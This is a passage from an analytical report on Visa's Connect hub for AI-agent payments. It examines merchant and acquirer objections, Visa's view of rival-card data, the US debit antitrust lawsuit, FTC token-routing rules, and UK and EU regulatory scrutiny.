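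The difference between the networks will matter most for purchases that customers can't return. If an agent buys concert tickets for the wrong night, the seller's ordinary return policy is unlikely to help. American Express requires a return only where one is possible, so its customer could still have a claim. Visa and Mastercard have not yet announced a comparable guarantee.

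## Objections from merchants, acquirers and competition authorities

Visa needs acquirers to sell Connect and merchants to use it, and both have reasons to be wary. No competition authority has publicly objected to Connect, but authorities have spent years examining Visa's other dealings with merchants. Some of those cases center on tokens and bundled prices, which Connect also involves.

### Acquirers that would be reselling a competitor's product

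Acquirers make their money from merchants, often by selling them a gateway and fraud checks along with card acceptance. With Connect, Visa can sell to the same merchants. McKee warns of "channel conflict", especially if large merchants buy Connect from Visa directly. An acquirer would be competing with a supplier whose rules it has to follow, and it couldn't drop Visa because few merchants could do without Visa cards.

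Visa replies that acquirers can offer Connect under their own names. A bank that serves thousands of small shops may not have the staff to support four agent protocols, so this could save it a lot of work, and the shops would still deal with the bank. Acquirers have also faced the same conflict with Cybersource for years, and many of them resell it.

Visa would still run Connect even if it carried the acquirer's name. Visa would set the wholesale price, choose the features and see which shops were getting orders from agents. An acquirer would want Visa to promise not to use that information to approach the acquirer's best customers, and McKee doesn't mention such a promise. The acquirers that most need the offer also have the least power to negotiate its price.

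### Merchants' distrust of card networks

Merchants have been fighting Visa and Mastercard over fees for decades. In June 2026 a US judge gave preliminary approval to a $38 billion settlement with merchants who accused the two networks of charging too much to process credit card payments (BNN Bloomberg, *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval*, 2026). *PINless Routing* (Navale, 2026) cites an estimate by CMSPI, a consultancy that advises merchants on payments, that fee changes from April 2026 may cost merchants up to $3 billion a year. A retailer with this history may not want a card network to handle its catalog and checkout as well.

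Such a retailer might also worry about having fewer alternatives. EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* argues that merchants who use Connect will have less reason to build direct connections to Mastercard, Stripe or Google, and that competition will shift to "who controls the gateway". If Visa later raised the price of Connect, a merchant without those direct connections would have few other options.

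The best answer to merchants' objections comes from McKee, who writes that Visa designed Connect to let merchants keep their customer data, their view of transactions and their relationship with the shopper. His June 2026 report is syndicated research that Visa has licensed and hosts on its website. The report criticizes the product, so it isn't an advertisement, but Visa is unlikely to have hosted a report it disliked.

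McKee's view is favorable overall. He expects the companies that make agent payments compatible and trustworthy to hold some of the most valuable positions in the market, and he calls Visa "uniquely positioned" to become one. The strengths he lists include Visa's global reach, its tokens and the number of shops that already accept its cards. The weaknesses include merchants' suspicion of a card network with more influence over their business and the lack of proof that Connect pays for itself. He adds that competition from many directions could stop Connect from becoming the standard way to connect. Visa had most of the strengths before Connect, and most of the weaknesses and threats concern whether merchants and acquirers will let Visa use those strengths in a new business.

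The claim about customer data is also narrower than it sounds, because a merchant can keep its data while Visa has a copy of some of it. The claim therefore addresses merchants' fear of losing customers better than their fear of being watched. Visa has a fair point about the shopper relationship. When someone buys shoes inside a chat, the company that runs the assistant is much better placed than Visa to steer them to another shop next time.

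Merchants' practical demands seem modest. According to PYMNTS, they treat agents as one more sales channel that has to work with their existing checkout. Tokens can help by linking an agent's purchase to a later return or refund, for example when a buyer returns shoes to a store. But the same link could let whoever manages the tokens track a customer across channels, so a merchant should ask what Visa is allowed to do with it.

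### What Visa could do with payments on rival cards

To start a Mastercard payment, Connect has to know the card's brand, the shop and the amount. By adding up these details, Visa would learn how much agents spend on Mastercards, where they spend it and perhaps how often banks decline the payments. Every gateway learns such things about the payments it handles, but Visa, unlike Stripe and Adyen, competes with Mastercard to be the brand on a bank's cards. It could use the figures to decide which banks to court.

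No public evidence shows that Visa uses Connect this way. The most relevant evidence about its past conduct is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024), which opened a lawsuit over Visa's American debit card business. The complaint contains allegations, not findings, and Visa denies that it has an illegal monopoly.

| Concern | What Connect could make possible | What the Justice Department alleges Visa has done elsewhere |
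|---|---|---|
| Watching rivals | Visa sees the brand, shop and amount of each payment | Made PayPal share information so that Visa could monitor how well its product was doing |
| Ordering the cards | Connect offers or charges a Visa card first when the buyer has saved several | Kept contract terms with PayPal that favor Visa payment methods over alternatives |
| Pricing in bundles | A merchant gets Connect cheaply if it sends more payments to Visa's network | Offered discounts on credit card payments to win merchants' debit payments |

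Bundled pricing deserves the most attention because the department describes it as a repeated practice. The department alleges that Visa offered Google incentives on credit cards to win Google's debit payments, made a similar offer to a supermarket chain, and bundled its processing service for banks with contracts to issue Visa cards. A Visa employee allegedly wrote that if one large merchant walked away, "they will lose all credit value". Smaller debit networks have no credit card business to fund a matching offer. Connect's competitors could have the same difficulty, since Stripe can cut its own price but can't discount Visa's network fees.

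Few known rules would stop Visa from doing these things. The terms for Visa's card store limit which network can carry a payment, but they don't cover which card comes first or what Visa may learn from the payment. McKee gives no contract terms for Connect. Privacy law, the other networks' rules or a merchant's own contract may restrict how Visa uses the data. A large merchant or agent platform would do well to ask for clauses saying that Visa may use data about rival cards only to run the service, that the buyer's choice of card is final, and that the price of Connect doesn't depend on the merchant's other business with Visa.

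### The US lawsuit over debit cards

The Justice Department sued Visa on 24 September 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids monopolization and agreements that restrain trade. According to the complaint, Visa's network carries more than 60% of US debit transactions and collects over $7 billion a year in fees on them. The department says Visa protects this position by penalizing merchants and acquirers that send payments to other networks, and by paying potential competitors, including Apple, PayPal and Square, to be partners instead.

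The alleged penalties work because some debit payments, which the department calls non-contestable, can travel only over Visa's network. Its example is a restaurant that takes 100 payments a day on Visa debit cards, of which 50 are non-contestable. Visa charges 25 cents per payment if the restaurant sends it all 100, and 50 cents otherwise. If the restaurant sends Visa all 100, it pays $25. If it sends the other 50 to a cheaper network, it still owes Visa $25, so that network would have to charge nothing to match Visa's price.

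Agents could make this worse for the smaller networks. The department says that online debit payments may be "effectively non-contestable" when they use tokens, and that in 2023 only a tiny fraction of tokenized online payments went over an unaffiliated network. Suppose ten of the restaurant's online customers started ordering through agents, with tokens that only Visa could read. The restaurant would then have 60 non-contestable payments and would owe Visa $30 if it used another network for the remaining 40. That network would have to pay the restaurant 12.5 cents per payment to match Visa's deal.

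Visa can respond that its tokens reduce fraud and that its discounts for loyal customers still lower prices. In its formal response to the lawsuit, Visa said that it had legitimate business reasons for its conduct and that the benefits outweighed any harm to competition, according to Payments Dive. Visa's decisions may also not be the only reason other networks carry a small share of token payments, since many banks were slow to let those networks handle online payments at all. The department alleges that Visa sometimes encouraged the delay.

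Payments Dive reported that Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 because he found the allegations plausible, but that ruling did not decide whether they are true. In August 2026 a magistrate judge gave both sides until 29 January 2027 to finish gathering evidence. No trial date has been set, and Payments Dive expects a trial in 2028 unless the two sides settle. Merchants and cardholders are suing over the same conduct, but Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025) reports that Koeltl limited them to seeking an order that would change Visa's behavior.

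The department filed its complaint about 18 months before Visa announced Connect, so the case isn't about Connect. A ruling or settlement could still affect Connect, for instance by limiting how Visa prices its services together.

### Who chooses the network when an agent pays by debit card

US law gives merchants the right to choose which network handles a debit payment. The Durbin Amendment of 2010 requires banks to put at least two unaffiliated networks on every debit card and forbids the networks to stop merchants from choosing between them. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2022) clarified that the two-network requirement also covers online payments, effective July 2023. In practice, the acquirer usually picks the network for each payment, and the Federal Reserve notes that acquirers can take the merchant's preferences into account.

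Tokens complicate this, as a case against Mastercard showed. When people saved a Mastercard debit card in a phone wallet, Mastercard generally issued the token, so a competing network couldn't process the payment unless Mastercard converted the token. Mastercard did so for purchases in shops but refused for purchases online, according to the complaint summarized in Goodwin's *FTC Approves Consent Order With Payment Card Network Operator for EFTA Violations* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the routing rules against card networks, alleged that the refusal was illegal.

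Mastercard settled with the FTC and must now give a competing network the card number behind a token when that network needs it to process a debit payment. The FTC also barred Mastercard from preventing others from issuing their own tokens for its debit cards. The order became final in May 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Agrees With FTC Card Data Routing Order*. The National Retail Federation, which represents American retailers, noted that the order covers all online purchases, not just those made with wallets. That should include purchases by agents, although no authority has said so.

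The order binds only Mastercard, but the law behind it also applies to Visa. Visa would therefore take a risk if it flatly refused to convert tokens for online debit payments. In American Banker's *FTC orders Mastercard to open tokens to rival debit networks*, an FTC spokesperson declined to comment on whether the agency had held similar talks with Visa.

Take the debit card with Visa on the front and STAR as its second network, and suppose an agent uses a Visa token for it to buy the $120 shoes. If the shop prefers STAR because it is cheaper, four things have to go right:

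1. The buyer's bank has to let STAR, or another unaffiliated network, handle online payments without a PIN. Navale reports that this works for about 90% of online debit payments from banks subject to the federal fee cap.
2. The shop's acquirer has to rank STAR above Visa. It may have agreed not to, since the Justice Department alleges that Visa has routing deals with more than 180 of its largest merchants and acquirers.
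3. Visa has to convert the token for STAR.
4. The bank has to approve a payment that reaches it as an ordinary card number.

The last step could be a particular problem for agents. When the FTC asked for comments on the Mastercard order, Fiserv, the processor that owns STAR, worried that competing networks would get the card number without the results of the token's security checks, and that banks might therefore decline more of these payments than they would on Mastercard's network. The FTC replied that the order would still give merchants more choice than Mastercard's policy had. With an agent, the lost information could include evidence that the right agent was using the token, which a cautious bank would want to see. The risk of declined payments would give the shop a good commercial reason to avoid STAR, even though it had the legal right to choose it.

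If Connect starts the payment, it could also take over the acquirer's role in the second step. Connect might pass the token to the shop's acquirer and let the acquirer choose the network, or let the shop set its own order of preference. But if it sent every Visa debit token to Visa's network by default, the shop could lose that choice even though no one had refused it anything. That would look similar to the conduct the FTC alleged against Mastercard. Visa hasn't publicly explained which of these Connect does.

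An agent platform might want to choose the network as well, perhaps in return for a payment from Visa. A buyer can let an agent choose among her cards, but the rules are meant to let the merchant choose between the networks on a single debit card. It isn't clear how far those rules apply to a software company that is neither a bank nor a card network, and no authority appears to have addressed the question.

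### Action in Britain and the European Union

British regulators have addressed agent payments most explicitly, though not in a competition case. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial companies, said it would consider whether its rules needed to change to support such payments, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named secure consent, disputes and liability for mistakes among the biggest issues. These are mostly consumer protection issues.

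TrueLayer, which handles payments made directly from bank accounts, raises the competition objection in *Payment choice, not cards by default*. It warns that agents that pay by card could undo progress on payment choice in Britain. TrueLayer would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, but it has identified a real limit to Connect's openness, which Visa has promised only for cards.

In May 2026 the FCA also opened a competition investigation into Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Bloomberg Law's *Mastercard, Visa and PayPal Hit With UK Competition Probe* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns how people fund and use PayPal's wallet, and that the FCA has reached no conclusion. The investigation isn't known to cover AI agents, but it could still matter for them because agent platforms will have to agree on similar terms with the networks.

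The European Commission's inquiries into Visa and Mastercard are about fees. In June 2025 the Commission sent retailers and payment companies a questionnaire asking whether clearer, standardized summaries of the networks' fees would help, according to Pakistan Today's *EU regulators step up probe into Visa and Mastercard fee practices* (2025). The Capitol Forum's *EU Advances Visa, Mastercard Probes with New Questions, File Requests, Sources Say* (2026) reported in February that the Commission was adding complaints about the companies to its official files. Neither report indicates that the inquiries involve AI agents, but a new charge for Connect would add to the fees that merchants already find hard to understand.

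### Whether openness makes a case against Visa less likely

No authority has said how Connect affects Visa's legal position, so the arguments on both sides are inferences.

Connect's openness should help Visa against a claim that it shuts rivals out. Visa and Mastercard once barred their banks from issuing American Express and Discover cards, and a US appeals court held in 2003 that this was illegal. Connect does nearly the opposite by helping agents pay with those cards. Visa could also argue that Connect gives merchants more choice, and that those who dislike it can use Stripe or Adyen instead.

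On the other hand, a hub that carries rivals' payments gives Visa more ways to misuse its position. The Justice Department also objects to Visa's partnerships with potential competitors. It quotes an internal strategy to "partner with emerging players before they become disruptors", and says Visa was most worried about companies that had relationships with both buyers and merchants. A successful agent platform would have both kinds of relationship, and might eventually move money from buyers to merchants without a card. An authority that accepted the department's view could see Connect as a way to keep such platforms on cards.

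Connect is probably too small for now to attract a case of its own, and its established competitors would make it hard to argue that Visa dominates the business. Over time, openness to Mastercard and American Express may protect Visa less than expected, because the department's case is mainly about small debit networks and payments from bank accounts, the areas where Visa has promised the least.

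The legal risk seems greatest where Connect handles debit card payments, because Visa's alleged power there doesn't depend on Connect being popular. Visa could reduce this risk fairly easily by publishing how merchants can send an agent's debit payment over another network, and by committing to charge the same price for Connect whichever network carries the payment.
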